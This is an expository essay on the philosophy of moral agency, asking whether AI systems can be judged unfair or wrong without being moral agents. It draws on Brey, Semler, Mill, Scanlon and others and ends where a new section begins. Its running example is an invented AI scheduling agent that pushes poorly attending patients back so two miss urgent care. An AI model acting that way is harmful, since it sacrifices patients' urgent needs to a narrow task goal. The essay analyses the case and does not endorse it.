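# Judging AI Systems Morally Without Treating Them as Moral Agents

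## The claim and the terms it depends on

People routinely judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems in moral terms, calling a hiring program unfair, a chatbot dishonest or a driverless car reckless. Moral evaluation, in the broad sense, is any judgement of something as morally better or worse, permitted or forbidden, praiseworthy or blameworthy. Philosophers dispute how much such a judgement assumes about the machine. Some hold that saying a machine did wrong implies that it has a morality of its own, much as saying "she lied" implies that she knew the truth. Others hold that the speaker is judging conduct and its results, and need not suppose that the machine has a conscience or any grasp of right and wrong.

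The dispute is older than today's AI systems. Philosophers traditionally applied the term "moral agent" only to human beings. The philosopher of technology Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, traces how that changed. In 1992 Bruno Latour argued that speed bumps enforce moral rules much as police officers do. From 2000, other writers proposed that sufficiently autonomous robots and software could be moral agents too. Brey thinks this extension is a mistake because it obscures important differences between people and artefacts, but agrees that artefacts play moral roles that ethics had largely overlooked.

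### An invented case

A hypothetical case illustrates the disagreement. A clinic gives its appointment list to an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. The agent moves patients with poor attendance records to the back of the queue, and two of them miss urgent care. The example leaves open what the clinic asked for, why the agent gave attendance so much weight, and whether anyone could have noticed in time.

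People who hear about it might say any of the following:

- It is bad that two people went without urgent care.
- The queue is unfair to people who missed appointments because they work shifts or depend on buses.
- The agent harmed two patients.
- The agent broke a rule that every clinic should follow, which is that urgent cases come first.
- The agent acted wrongly. It ought to have looked at how urgent each case was.
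- The agent was trying to keep the doctors' hours full and did not care who paid for it.
- Nobody should put this agent in a hospital, because it would do the same thing there.
- The agent is to blame.
- The clinic's managers are to blame, or the company that sold them the agent.

We can regret that two people missed care without a theory of machine minds, just as we could if a flood had blocked the road to the clinic. Complaining that the agent "did not care" is different, because it seems to imply that the agent is someone who can be callous. Much of what people want to say about AI systems goes further than the first remark but doesn't imply as much as the second.

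### Three versions of the claim

The claim that people can judge AI systems morally without treating them as moral agents has conceptual, practical and factual versions, which are easy to confuse.

The conceptual version of the claim is that moral evaluation does not presuppose moral agency. Someone can call the clinic's queue unfair, and mean it as a moral criticism, without implying that the agent can act on moral considerations. Brey gives the example of a computer network that randomly gives extra bandwidth to some users, which is less just than one that gives everybody the same. This is a moral comparison of two machines, and it doesn't assume that either one deliberates. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, makes a similar point about driverless cars in situations where somebody will get hurt. Human observers can clearly evaluate the ethical implications of what the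 car does, but their verdict does not establish that the car recognised a dilemma, since its behaviour may come from a learned statistical association or a fixed rule. Both examples concern outcomes, though, so they show less about the sentence "the car acted wrongly". Sifakis reserves the term "ethical violation" for decisions that knowingly break a moral norm.

The practical version says that people can use engineering and institutions to get AI systems to behave well without building a morality into them. The clinic's supplier might bar the agent from moving anyone with an urgent referral, and the clinic might have a receptionist check the list each morning. If measures like these are enough, nobody has to teach the agent why urgency matters.

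The factual version of the claim is that no present AI system is a moral agent. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, defends it for large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and for systems that learn by trial and reward. Semler argues that these systems lack both the mental states required for intentional action and responsiveness to moral reasons. This conclusion dates from January 2025 and might not hold for later systems. Semler accepts that an AI system could be a moral agent in principle. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) also allows for this. It holds that AI systems with free will "may eventually become candidates" for moral responsibility, which requires both free will and a capacity for moral cognition.

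The versions are logically independent. Someone who expects machines to become moral agents within ten years can still hold that calling the clinic's queue unfair has never required a moral agent. Someone else can consistently think that the queue's unfairness has nothing to do with the agent's conscience and that the best remedy is to give the next agent something like a conscience, because the conceptual version is about what a criticism means, not which remedy works.

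Published authors mix the versions in this way. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the contributors Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson want machines that make ethical decisions and act on them, so they reject the practical version, at least for machines that work on their own. Yet they say that such machines lack the qualities that let people hold humans morally responsible, and they welcome this because they want the blame to fall on designers and builders. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) also denies that AI systems are moral agents but draws the opposite practical lesson, that public offices must place them inside complete networks of human moral agency. Semler's combination is the most awkward for the claim. Semler accepts the factual version and holds that only moral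 agents of some kind can act wrongly, so no present AI system has ever done anything morally wrong on this view.

### Agents, patients and consciences

"Moral agent" is a technical term, and philosophers do not agree on its definition. Brey finds three features in most accounts. A moral agent can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong; others expect it to follow moral standards; and it is morally responsible for its actions and accountable for their consequences. Brey gives the example of a person who finds a wallet, weighs what to do, judges that handing it to the police is right, and does so for that reason. On this standard view, adults with ordinary powers of reasoning are moral agents, and young children and animals are not.

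The three features can occur separately. Semler counts eight things that philosophers have meant by moral agency, among them having moral obligations, being open to praise and blame, acting competently in moral matters, and being autonomous. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025), a journal article, defines a moral agent as a "genuine source of moral action", roughly an entity that can act from moral reasons and can be morally responsible. This definition is close to the standard view and does not mention consciousness. In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) propose to stop debating what moral agency requires and ask instead how far people should include machines in their moral practices. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) treats the relevant standing as something that people confer and that no system could have on its own.

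A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, or whose interests count morally for its own sake. Babies, for example, are moral patients but not moral agents. Semler reads most philosophers as assuming that every moral agent is also a moral patient, but sees no obvious reason to rule out an agent that is not. Whether anyone could wrong the scheduling agent is a separate question from whether the agent could do wrong.

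An artificial conscience, in the weak sense, is a machine's capacity to check its own conduct against moral standards. In the strong sense, it also includes moral understanding or feeling. Sifakis distinguishes between blocking an action, representing a norm and understanding it, which helps to clarify both senses. If the clinic's software rejects every attempt to delay an urgent patient, the agent is blocked but has not shown that it recognises a prohibition, so it does not yet have a conscience in either sense. If the agent stores a rule against delaying urgent patients and consults it before each change, it has a conscience in the weak sense.

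A weak conscience guarantees less than one might hope, because an agent can represent a norm and still break it in favour of another goal. Sifakis writes this case as

does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬may(x, a))

which reads: agent x performs action a while its knowledge base represents a as not permitted. "Knows" means only that the proposition sits in the knowledge base. The formula could therefore be true of a scheduling agent with no understanding of why delay is bad for sick people. The strong sense asks for that understanding, or for something like distress at the delay, and even these might come apart. Semler, in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, imagines future systems that act from morality, rather than merely in accordance with it, and yet have no experiences or felt emotions at all.

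"Trajectory" also needs a definition, since people morally judge whole stretches of behaviour as well as single acts. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions that a system passes through in one run. Sifakis describes an agent's behaviour this way, with its state changing both when it acts and when something happens that it did not choose. At the clinic, the agent moves a name down, a patient telephones to cancel, an urgent referral arrives, and the agent moves another name. Each move might look harmless even though the whole sequence leaves somebody without a doctor. The word can also mean the longer course of AI development, as when people worry about where the technology is heading, but one bad morning at a clinic is weak evidence about that.

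### AI ethics and machine ethics

AI ethics is the moral evaluation of how AI systems are made, how they are used and how they behave. Machine ethics is the attempt to give machines moral capacities. Poulsen and colleagues make much the same distinction within one broad field. In their account, the larger branch is about how human developers should behave to minimise harm from poor design, inappropriate application or misuse. The smaller branch, machine ethics, is about how robots and AIs can themselves behave ethically. Asaro, in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, adds a further topic, the ethics of how people treat robots, which bears on whether robots are moral patients.

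Much work in AI ethics takes no position on machine morality. Wong and Simon (2020), in *Thinking about 'ethics' in the ethics of AI*, imagine an app through which residents report road damage and an algorithm that ranks the repairs. If fewer people in poor districts own smartphones, fewer reports will come from their streets, and the ranking can widen the gap between rich and poor areas. One can make this criticism knowing only about smartphone ownership and road damage. The clinic's attendance records may mislead in the same way, since a missed appointment may have more to do with bus routes than with the patient. Wong and Simon also criticise machine ethics for a "truncated" view of ethics that separates moral decisions from their social setting. They would share the work of ethical reflection among designers, policy-makers, users and the public.

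Machine ethicists have replies. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, thinks robots may someday make good ethical decisions based on moral understanding, at least in limited situations, and asks whether anyone can risk not trying. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, conclude that the reasons for continuing to develop such machines responsibly outweigh the reasons against. They can all accept the conceptual version of the claim, because a person can want a better scheduling agent and still think the present one's queue is unfair, whatever goes on inside it.

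The field's preferred term, "artificial moral agent", is confusing because it means a machine whose makers intend it to make moral decisions, whether or not it is a moral agent in the standard sense. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions a substantial reading on which artificial moral agents have rights and responsibilities, whereas the Andersons use "ethical machine" for something that bears no responsibility. Someone who hears that a clinic has bought an artificial moral agent therefore knows what its makers intended it to do, but not whether it can do wrong.

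### The opposing argument

Against the conceptual version stands an argument that many people find natural once somebody states it:

1. To call conduct wrong is to imply that the one who acted ought to have done otherwise.
2. Only a being that can take guidance from moral reasons is subject to such an "ought".
3. So anyone who judges an AI system's conduct wrong presupposes that the system is such a being.

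The opening premise draws on ordinary speech, in which "That was wrong, though there was no call to do anything else" sounds like a contradiction. The premise about guidance draws on Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, which holds that to say moral standards govern someone's behaviour is to say that it "should be guided by and hence evaluated under those standards". The "hence" ties evaluation under a moral standard to guidance by it, so a thing that no standard could guide seems to fall outside the evaluation too.

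Semler argues for a similar conclusion from examples. If a pedestrian slips on a patch of ice and hurts their back, the fall is bad, but the ice did nothing wrong. Unlike the ice, a lion that kills a gazelle does act, but it does no wrong either, because it has no concept of wrongness. When people say that a faulty computer is "doing the wrong thing", Semler takes them to mean that it is failing at its function, which is not a moral criticism. Semler's argument also doesn't depend on blame, since a child who punches a classmate acts wrongly even if the child is not yet fully responsible. The child has some concept of right and wrong, which the lion lacks, and Semler thinks it would be unfair to hold an agent to standards that it has no concepts to make sense of.

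The argument concerns the word "wrong" and related terms. People who accept it can still say that the missed care was bad, and it does not affect the practical or the factual version. It also leaves open whether the clinic's agent acted wrongly. Someone who is sure that it did will infer that moral reasons can guide it, while someone who is sure that they cannot will infer that "wrong" was a mistake, and that the case involves two harmed patients and perhaps some negligent managers, but no wrongdoing by the agent. Anyone who wants to keep calling the agent's action wrong while doubting that moral reasons can guide it has to reject a premise.

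## Kinds of moral judgement and what each presupposes

The opposing argument concerns the word "wrong", but people judge things in other ways too. They say that a state of affairs is bad, that a thing failed at its job or fell short of a standard somebody set for it, that an action was wrong, or that someone is to blame. Each judgement assumes more about its object than the one before.

A value judgement, such as "it is bad that the village flooded", assumes little beyond a view about what makes lives go well or badly. The speaker doesn't need any view about the storm that caused the flood.

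A judgement of failure assumes a standard. A smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire has failed, because its makers built it to sound and people went to sleep relying on it. A storm can't fail, since nobody made it for a purpose. A thing can also fail without causing harm. An alarm with a dead battery is defective even if the house never burns down. Many standards are technical, but people set some for moral reasons. If a clinic requires its booking software to treat patients fairly and the software doesn't, the complaint is moral, although it has the same structure as the complaint about the alarm.

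A deontic judgement, for example that an action was wrong or forbidden, presupposes that there was an action, and perhaps much more. A responsibility judgement, that someone deserves blame, also presupposes that it would be fair to hold them to account. The table applies all four kinds of judgement to a storm, the alarm, a young child who hits a classmate, an adult forced to steal a dog, and the clinic's scheduling agent. The answers about wrongdoing and blame follow Semler's account, and other philosophers would answer differently.

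| | Is the outcome bad? | Did it fail a function or standard? | Did it act wrongly? | Is it to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | Yes | No, it has no function | No | No |
| Silent smoke alarm | Yes, if there is a fire | Yes | No | No, though its maker may be |
| Young child who hits a classmate | Yes | Yes, the school forbids hitting | Yes, if the child has some concept of wrongness | No, or not fully |
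| Adult forced to steal a dog | Yes | Yes, theft is illegal | Yes | No |
| Clinic's agent | Yes | Yes, if the clinic wanted urgent cases first | Only if it acts intentionally and has moral concepts | Only if it also responds to moral reasons and understands them |

We can decide whether the outcome was bad, or whether the clinic's agent broke the clinic's rule, without examining the agent's internal workings, but on this account, whether the agent did wrong depends on those workings.

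### Wrongdoing without blame

Semler separates wrongdoing from blame by distinguishing two types of moral agent. A deontic moral agent is a being whose actions can be morally wrong. A responsible moral agent can also be accountable for those actions, meaning it can deserve blame for them. Every responsible agent is also a deontic agent, because a being must be able to do wrong to be accountable for it, but some deontic agents never become responsible ones.

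Deontic agency requires the ability to act intentionally and the possession of moral concepts. For Semler, a being acts intentionally when its behaviour arises in some way from mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. Possessing moral concepts takes more than following moral rules. Semler illustrates this with a toddler who shares his toys only because sharing gets him someone to play with, and who would stop if refusing brought him more playtime.

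Responsible agency requires two more capacities. The being must respond to moral reasons, which means it sees them as counting for or against an action and can change what it does because of them. It must also understand why its actions matter morally and how moral reasons bear on one another. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler argues that a being could have all four capacities without being conscious.

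The evidence for the distinction comes from beings who seem to do wrong without deserving blame. Semler borrows the example of Lennie, from John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, from the philosopher Michael McKenna. Lennie has a serious cognitive impairment and kills several animals and finally a person. He doesn't intend to, but he knows, to some extent, that he has done wrong. Psychopaths may be another case, if they know which actions are wrong but can't fully appreciate the reasons against them. Semler concedes that studies of their moral reasoning are few and their findings often conflict. Children are the most familiar case. Adults expect them to follow basic moral norms, but neither ordinary morality nor the law holds them fully responsible when they don't.

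One objection is that "deontic agent" is just a name for the lower end of a scale of responsibility, rather than a separate category. A child of eight is somewhat responsible, and a teenager more so. Semler replies that responsibility comes in degrees, but that it makes no sense to say someone is to some degree the kind of being whose actions can be right or wrong. A single action can still be right in some ways and wrong in others.

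Semler also gives the case of Kanav, who steals a coworker's dog because somebody coerces him. People who learn about the coercion would stop blaming Kanav but still say he did something wrong. If one action can be wrong without anyone deserving blame for it, there could be a being whose wrong actions are all like that.

A critic could answer that Kanav's theft is wrong only because Kanav is, in general, a responsible adult. Semler finds this implausible because it makes a more sophisticated capacity necessary for a less sophisticated one, even when the more sophisticated one isn't being used. That reply assumes that moral agency consists of abilities that build on one another, with accountability as the most advanced. Someone who thinks that moral requirements are demands people make of one another could say that the ability to answer those demands comes first. The dog case also depends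 on the threat, which Semler leaves unspecified. If the coercer was about to kill Kanav's daughter, many people would say that taking the dog was permissible, so the case would no longer be an example of blameless wrongdoing. It works better with a threat serious enough to excuse Kanav but not to justify the theft.

The opposite objection is that mere deontic agents aren't moral agents at all, because people also apply words like "wrong" and "unjust" to things that obviously have no agency. Semler's point that faulty computers only fail at their function doesn't cover talk about justice and populations, so that needs a separate answer. A world of a million happy people is better than a world of a million unhappy ones, but someone who says so hasn't yet called anything wrong. It would be wrong for someone to bring about the unhappy world, and that judgement is about whoever does it.

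A variant of this objection holds that adults tell a child "that was wrong" only to train the child. Semler points out that people say the same about children they will never meet, including imaginary ones. They also say it about psychopaths, whom no lesson will improve. The psychopaths are better evidence against the objection, since adults discussing an absent child might be repeating a habit they formed while training children.

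Semler sets a high standard for responsibility, as the case of Huckleberry Finn shows. Huck believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but protects him anyway. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck responds to real moral reasons without recognising them as such. Semler accepts this but denies that Huck deserves moral praise, because Huck doesn't understand why what he did was right. Many readers would praise Huck, so they will want a lower standard.

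On Semler's view, only "morally wrong" in the strict sense requires a being that can act intentionally and has moral concepts. "Bad" needs no agent, and neither do "better", "worse" or "unfair" as descriptions of how things turned out. Semler thinks no existing AI system qualifies as such a being, but a patient can still call the clinic's queue unfair. The distinction also affects arguments about where to use AI. People who oppose autonomous weapons or computer judges often give as their reason that AI systems are not moral agents, according to a 2023 University of Oxford seminar notice. They might mean that such a system can't do wrong or that it can't answer for wrongs, which are different objections.

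### Two faces of responsibility

Blame can be divided further. In a 1996 reply to Susan Wolf, the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two "faces" of responsibility, attributability and accountability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Wolf had criticised theories on which people are responsible for whatever results from their own values. She thought that, on these theories, cruelty could be attributed only superficially to someone whose terrible values came from a traumatic childhood, and that real blame requires the person to be able to form their values in light of what is true and good.

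Behaviour is attributable to a person, in Watson's sense, when it comes from their values. Watson denied that attribution is superficial, because such behaviour can disclose the person's "fundamental evaluative orientation", which matters a great deal to anyone who has to deal with them. Accountability adds to attributability a demand that the person behave better, along with some adverse response if they don't, so it raises questions of fairness. As Levy summarises Watson's view in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, a person is accountable if it is fair to sanction them for what they did. Someone's cruelty might truly be theirs even if, because of a terrible upbringing, it would be unfair to hold them fully to account.

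Several remarks about the clinic make these different kinds of judgement. "The agent harmed two patients" can be a purely causal statement. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect has caused it, but may not be morally responsible for it. "The agent did not care who paid for it" is closer to a judgement of attributability, because it treats the reshuffled queue as a sign of what the agent values. "The agent is to blame" usually means that the agent is accountable. Semler allows that weaker forms of responsibility such as attributability might apply to merely deontic agents, so a being that can't deserve blame in the full sense could still be callous. But it would be callous only if its behaviour expressed its own values, and a program that weights attendance records heavily may have none.

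The coerced adult and the young child illustrate two ways to escape blame. Coercion gives Kanav an excuse. Others can still demand decent conduct of him, and they will blame him next week if he steals a cat for fun. A young child has an exemption, Watson's term for an idea of P. F. Strawson's, because others can't yet reasonably make that demand in full. Strawson wrote in 1962 that people take an "objective" attitude to anyone who is exempt, regarding them as somebody "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". An engineer who retrains the clinic's agent takes roughly this attitude to it. But Strawson was describing human beings whom others regard as unable to take a full part in human relationships, whereas for software this attitude may be the only one that ever made sense.

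### Tools by effects, agents by intentions

A smoke alarm with a dead battery is defective before it has had any effect. The common rule of thumb that we should judge tools by their effects and agents by their intentions is therefore too simple about tools. It is even more doubtful about agents, and moral philosophers have argued about that part for more than two centuries with only human beings in mind.

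Suppose Jane tells the police where a fugitive is hiding because she wants revenge, and Anita does the same out of public spirit. Sverdlik, in *Consequentialism, Moral Motivation and the Deontic Relevance of Motives*, uses these cases to ask whether a motive can make the difference between right and wrong. The classical consequentialists, who judged an action by its consequences, mostly thought it could not. Jeremy Bentham held that no type of motive is bad in itself, and that even revenge can lead people to useful actions, such as starting a prosecution. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1861 that the motive "has nothing to do with the morality of the action", though it has much to do with the worth of the agent. In his view, someone who saves a drowning person acts rightly even if he does it in the hope of being paid.

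J. Llewellyn Davies, a clergyman, objected with another rescue case, which Mill reprinted in a footnote to *Utilitarianism*. A tyrant's enemy jumps into the sea to escape, and the tyrant pulls him out in order to torture him more severely. Surely, Davies thought, this rescue is not morally right. Mill replied that Davies had confused motive with intention. A motive is the feeling that makes someone will an action, and it affects only how we judge the person. An intention is what the person wills to do, and the morality of the action depends "entirely" on it. The tyrant wills a rescue followed by torture, so his action is quite different from that of the man who hopes for a reward.

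Mill held that intentions bear on whether an action is right but motives don't, which makes it hard to draw a clean line between effects and intentions. In Sverdlik's reconstruction of the case against motives, consequentialists judge an action only by what it leads to, and a motive is one of the action's causes, so it can't alter whether the action was right. But intentions precede their effects too, and Mill could keep them only because he thought of an action as a volition together with its effect. Sverdlik argues that even a consequentialist can admit rare cases in which the motive matters. One argument for this draws on G. E. Moore's view that some attitudes, such as hatred of what is good, are bad in themselves. If so, a bad motive might lower the value of an action whose results are otherwise fine.

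Other consequentialists apply the same standard of rightness to tools and agents. Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Global Consequentialism*, define the right *x*, for any kind of thing one can evaluate, as the available *x* that maximises value. Their definition covers motives and rules as well as actions, and on its purest reading it extends to climates and eye colours. A scheduling program could then be right or wrong in the same sense as a doctor's decision, without having a mind.

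Most resistance to this view concerns whether "right" still means anything distinctive when applied so widely. *Adams' Critique of Global Consequentialism* (2020) quotes Robert Adams's doubt that testing everything directly by its usefulness produces something "that counts as a morality". He worried that the most useful motives and the most useful kind of conscience may not fit together with the most useful actions in the way a morality needs. McElwee (2019), in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, argues that consequentialist claims about things other than actions are most plausible as claims about what people have reason to do. In the clinic, "this is the wrong scheduling program" would mean that the managers have reason to replace it. McElwee adds that other ethical concepts concern what there is reason to feel, and that consequences are a poor guide to those reasons. This seems right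 about blame. Resenting the clinic's software might be useful, for instance if it got the software fixed sooner, but that wouldn't show that the software deserved resentment.

Greaves (2020), in *Global consequentialism*, defends a more restricted version of global consequentialism. It evaluates by consequences only the kinds of thing that are proper objects of deontic assessment, which arguably include decision procedures, character traits and public moral codes. This excludes climates, but software is an odd case because a program carries out a decision procedure. If the procedure can be wrong, someone could condemn it without accusing the program of anything. Pettit, in *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited*, suggests that it is hard to avoid being a consequentialist about institutions, which affect everybody but are not options that someone chooses in the moment.

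Intention has a much larger role in the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas on self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a traditional version with four conditions. An action with a good and a bad effect is permissible if:

- the action is good in itself, or at least morally indifferent;
- the agent does not will the bad effect, and would avoid it if the good effect were possible without it;
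- the good effect does not come about by means of the bad one;
- the good effect is important enough to compensate for the bad one.

The standard illustration compares two bombers in a just war. The tactical bomber destroys a military target, foreseeing that the bombs will also kill civilians nearby. The terror bomber sets out to kill the same number of civilians in order to break the enemy's will. Even if the effects are identical, the doctrine permits only the tactical bombing.

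Even defenders of the doctrine of double effect do not judge agents by their intentions alone. A doctor who gives a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones, intending only to relieve the pain, has acted terribly, because the death far outweighs the benefit and a smaller dose would have been enough. Intended harm isn't always wrong either, since a surgeon may deliberately amputate a leg to save a life.

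Judith Jarvis Thomson rejected the doctrine altogether. Suppose a pilot asks whether he may bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital, and we answer that it depends on what he would be intending. Thomson called this "a queer performance", because the pilot should be looking at the facts about the facility and the hospital rather than at his own intentions. She also imagined Alfred, who buys what he thinks is poison to kill his dying wife, when it is in fact the only cure. Thomson thought Alfred may certainly give it to her, despite his murderous intention.

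McMahan (2009) answers both arguments in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*. A pilot who already plans to kill the children for the effect their deaths will have may want to know whether he may bomb the facility for that reason, and "no" is a sensible reply. Alfred may give his wife the medicine, but not in order to kill her. McMahan admits that Alfred's false belief complicates this, because an action can be permissible relative to the facts but impermissible relative to what the agent believes. This weakens the example considerably, because "May Alfred give it to her?" would have several answers even if Alfred loved his wife and was only mistaken about the bottle.

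T. M. Scanlon argues in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that defenders of double effect conflate two questions. The "deliberative" question is whether a person may do something, and the "critical" question is whether they decided in the right way. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, illustrates the difference with a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture purely for the publicity. The tyrant does what morality demands, but his reasons give the action what Scanlon would call an ugly "meaning". Scanlon ties blame to this meaning, so one can blame the tyrant without judging his act impermissible.

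In *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, Lillehammer (2010) says Scanlon accepts that intention can matter to permissibility, for instance when an intention to harm someone is evidence of what will happen next. It can also matter when people exploit appearances, as when a man pretends to care about a rich relative's health to get into the will. Scanlon explains that case by a more basic requirement not to mislead people.

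Lillehammer offers a case that is hard to explain this way. A man tells your friends, in front of you, that you entered a talent competition and that the judges turned away in disgust. This is true and would have come out anyway, but he says it only to humiliate you. His intention seems to be part of what the action is, and the fact that he was humiliating you seems to fully explain why it was wrong. Scanlon could say that the wrong lies in exploiting your vulnerability, but this is less convincing than the simpler explanation, and such cases are fairly common.

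It is hard to measure how far philosophers accept this. McMahan, who defends the relevance of intention, wrote in 2009 that criticism of double effect had probably made it a minority position among moral philosophers. McMahan also describes a commander who must choose between two pilots for a justified raid. One would fly it for the right reason but would probably miss, and the other is highly skilled but wants to terrorise civilians. McMahan thinks the commander may send the skilled pilot, even though that pilot will be acting impermissibly. On this view, the pilot's intention counts against the pilot's act but not against the commander's decision, although both concern the same bombing.

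The rule of thumb therefore favours some moral theories over others. Act consequentialists judge human actions by their effects, Mill considers intention but not motive, defenders of double effect require an act to pass tests of both intention and proportion, and Scanlon thinks intention mostly affects how we should regard the agent. So nobody can dismiss a moral judgement of the clinic's software for being based on effects, since respectable theories judge doctors that way too.

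Thomson's and Scanlon's arguments don't imply that a mindless thing can act impermissibly. Scanlon holds that questions of permissibility arise only about alternatives that a competent agent can choose between. He sets intention aside partly for this reason, since he thinks people can't simply choose what to see as a reason. Semler's requirement also survives, because Semler asks whether a being can act intentionally at all, while Thomson asks whether having one intention rather than another makes an action wrong. On Semler's account, Lennie acted wrongly even though he never intended to kill anyone.

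### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

The opposing argument moves from "wrong" to "ought to have done otherwise", but "ought" is ambiguous. In *Ought, Agents, and Actions*, Schroeder (2010) imagines Luckless Larry, who has lost his family, his job and his health insurance just as he needs expensive treatment for kidney disease. If there is any justice in the world, Larry ought to win the lottery. But if he asks what to do, nobody will tell him that he ought to win the lottery.

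Schroeder calls the "ought" of justice evaluative and the "ought" of advice deliberative. Older writers called them "ought to be" and "ought to do". The evaluative "ought" applies to a whole proposition and can be written OUGHT(*p*), which means roughly that *p* would be the case if things were ideal, as in "There ought to be world peace". The deliberative "ought", on Schroeder's view, relates an agent to an action within the agent's power. It settles what to advise and what to do, and the agent is accountable for not doing what it requires. If Larry ought to win the lottery in the evaluative sense, he isn't accountable for failing to win it, and a meeting that ought to start at noon isn't accountable for starting late.

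An evaluative "ought" can have the same grammar as an instruction. "The meeting ought to start at noon" means the same as "it ought to be that the meeting starts at noon", just as "the meeting seemed to start at noon" means the same as "it seemed that the meeting started at noon". When the subject is a person, as in "Larry ought to win", the sentence looks like an instruction to Larry, although it only describes how things should go. Under Schroeder's test, the "ought" is evaluative if the sentence can be rewritten with "it ought to be that" and keep its meaning.

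Finlay and Snedegar, in *One Ought Too Many*, reject the view that "ought" has two senses. They argue that it always applies to a whole proposition, and that this single account can explain both evaluative and deliberative readings of the same sentence. For judging machines, it doesn't matter who is right about the semantics, as long as both readings exist.

"The agent ought to have put urgent patients first" has both an evaluative and a deliberative reading. On the evaluative reading, it ought to have been the case that the agent put them first, just as an alarm ought to have gone off. On the deliberative reading, the agent was required to put them first and is accountable for ignoring that requirement.

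### Where the opposing argument fails

One premise of the argument is that if it is wrong to do something, one ought not to do it. The other is that "ought" applies only to those who can be guided by it. The argument works only if "ought" means the same thing in both premises.

Someone who says only that it is bad that two patients missed urgent care hasn't called anyone's conduct wrong, so the premise about "wrong" doesn't apply. At most, the speaker implies that things ought to have gone differently, which one can also say about a flood.

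The premise about guidance is false for judgements of failure. A clinic manager who says that the agent ought to have put urgent patients first may mean this evaluatively. The claim is then true, and it can be a serious moral criticism if the clinic set the standard for moral reasons. But an evaluative "ought" can also apply to a smoke alarm or a meeting, neither of which takes guidance. So someone can accept "the agent got this wrong" as a criticism of this kind without concluding anything about the agent's mind.

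The argument is strongest for strict wrongness, where the "ought" is deliberative and it is hard to see how something that can't deliberate could be subject to it. Even so, the premise about guidance is too demanding if it means that the being must respond to moral reasons. Semler's psychopath knows that hurting people is wrong, doesn't see this as a reason to stop, and still acts wrongly. If Semler is right, strict wrongness presupposes a being that acts intentionally and has some moral concepts. This account is slightly unstable, since Semler also holds that having moral concepts is what enables a being to act for moral reasons. A psychopath who never sees moral considerations as reasons has the concepts but apparently lacks that ability.

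The conclusion is correct for blame in the accountability sense, and even understated, because it is fair to hold a being to account only if it understands moral reasons as well as responding to them. Attributability requires less, but the being must still have values that its conduct can express.

A global consequentialist can reject the premise about guidance, even for strict wrongness, by saying that a scheduling program is wrong whenever a better one is available. But this implies that a climate can be wrong in the same sense, and most people who accuse the clinic's agent of acting wrongly probably mean something they wouldn't say about a drought. Semler admits to having no argument that would persuade a consequentialist who thinks moral agency as such doesn't matter.

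## Judging a system by its effects and by rules

A speed bump has no mind, but a town can build one for moral reasons, and it can make a street better or worse for the people who live there. Long before AI agents existed, philosophers of technology argued about whether these facts make a speed bump a moral agent.

### Speed bumps and seat belts

Bruno Latour compared speed bumps with police officers because a town can use either to slow cars down in a crowded neighbourhood. As Brey explains Latour's view, both carry a "program of action", in this case that cars on the street go no faster than 30 miles an hour. Latour calls anything that carries such a program an agent, or "actant". He considers it a moral agent if the program enforces a moral rule.

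Latour didn't think things do this by themselves. In another of his examples, a light flashes in the car to make the driver put on a seat belt. The driver, the car, its engineers and the police together "are making me be moral", in his words. He thought that people don't act alone either, since the light, the engineers and the police are among the causes of the driver putting on the belt. On this view, agency belongs to the whole network, and calling the driver the agent only focuses attention on one part of it.

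Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson argued in 2004 that an agent must have effects and intentionality but needs no mind. In philosophy, intentionality means being directed at something, as a fear of dogs is directed at dogs. Powers and Johnson thought that artefacts have it too. A telephone is directed at human fingers, ears and speech because its designers made it that way, and a speed bump is directed at cars. On their view, the speed bump is therefore an agent, but a pothole that slows traffic just as much is not. The bump is also a moral agent, because it enforces moral rules and affects moral patients. But they hold its designers responsible for what it does, so they mean less by "moral agent" than the phrase suggests.

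Brey judges this wider concept of agency by its usefulness. A good concept draws attention to something important without hiding something else that matters, and he objects that this one hides what is special about human action.

People act for reasons. When we ask why someone braked, we want to know what they believed and wanted, which tells us more than the physical causes would. A speed bump has no beliefs or desires. It has only what John Searle called derived intentionality, a directedness that comes from the people who made it. Brey points out that a car slows down at a speed bump because designers and traffic controllers intend speed bumps to slow cars, not because the speed bump intends it to.

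The wider concept also leaves out a difference in how we can change things. We can rebuild or remove a speed bump, whereas we can reason with a driver, plead with them, threaten them, or ask them to defend what they did.

A supporter of the wider concept could keep all these distinctions and apply them whenever the agent is human. Brey replies that features dropped from a basic concept become less central to people's thinking, but gives no evidence for this psychological prediction. Chemists talk about "oxidising agents" without, as far as anyone can tell, thinking less clearly about human agency. The point about how we change things is stronger, although AI agents complicate it. Brey wrote in 2014, and a clinic today can change what its scheduling agent does by typing a sentence to it, which looks like talking to a person even if the sentence works only as another setting.

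### Moral factors

Brey's alternative is structural ethics, the moral study of networks made up of people and things. It works alongside individual ethics, which studies persons and their actions. A moral factor is anything in a network that helps determine a moral outcome or someone's moral behaviour, such as the speed bump or the driver.

A moral factor is positive if it helps uphold a given moral principle and negative if it works against it. It is intentional if somebody meant it to have that effect and accidental otherwise. The table sorts Brey's examples by their relation to the principle that people should drive safely.

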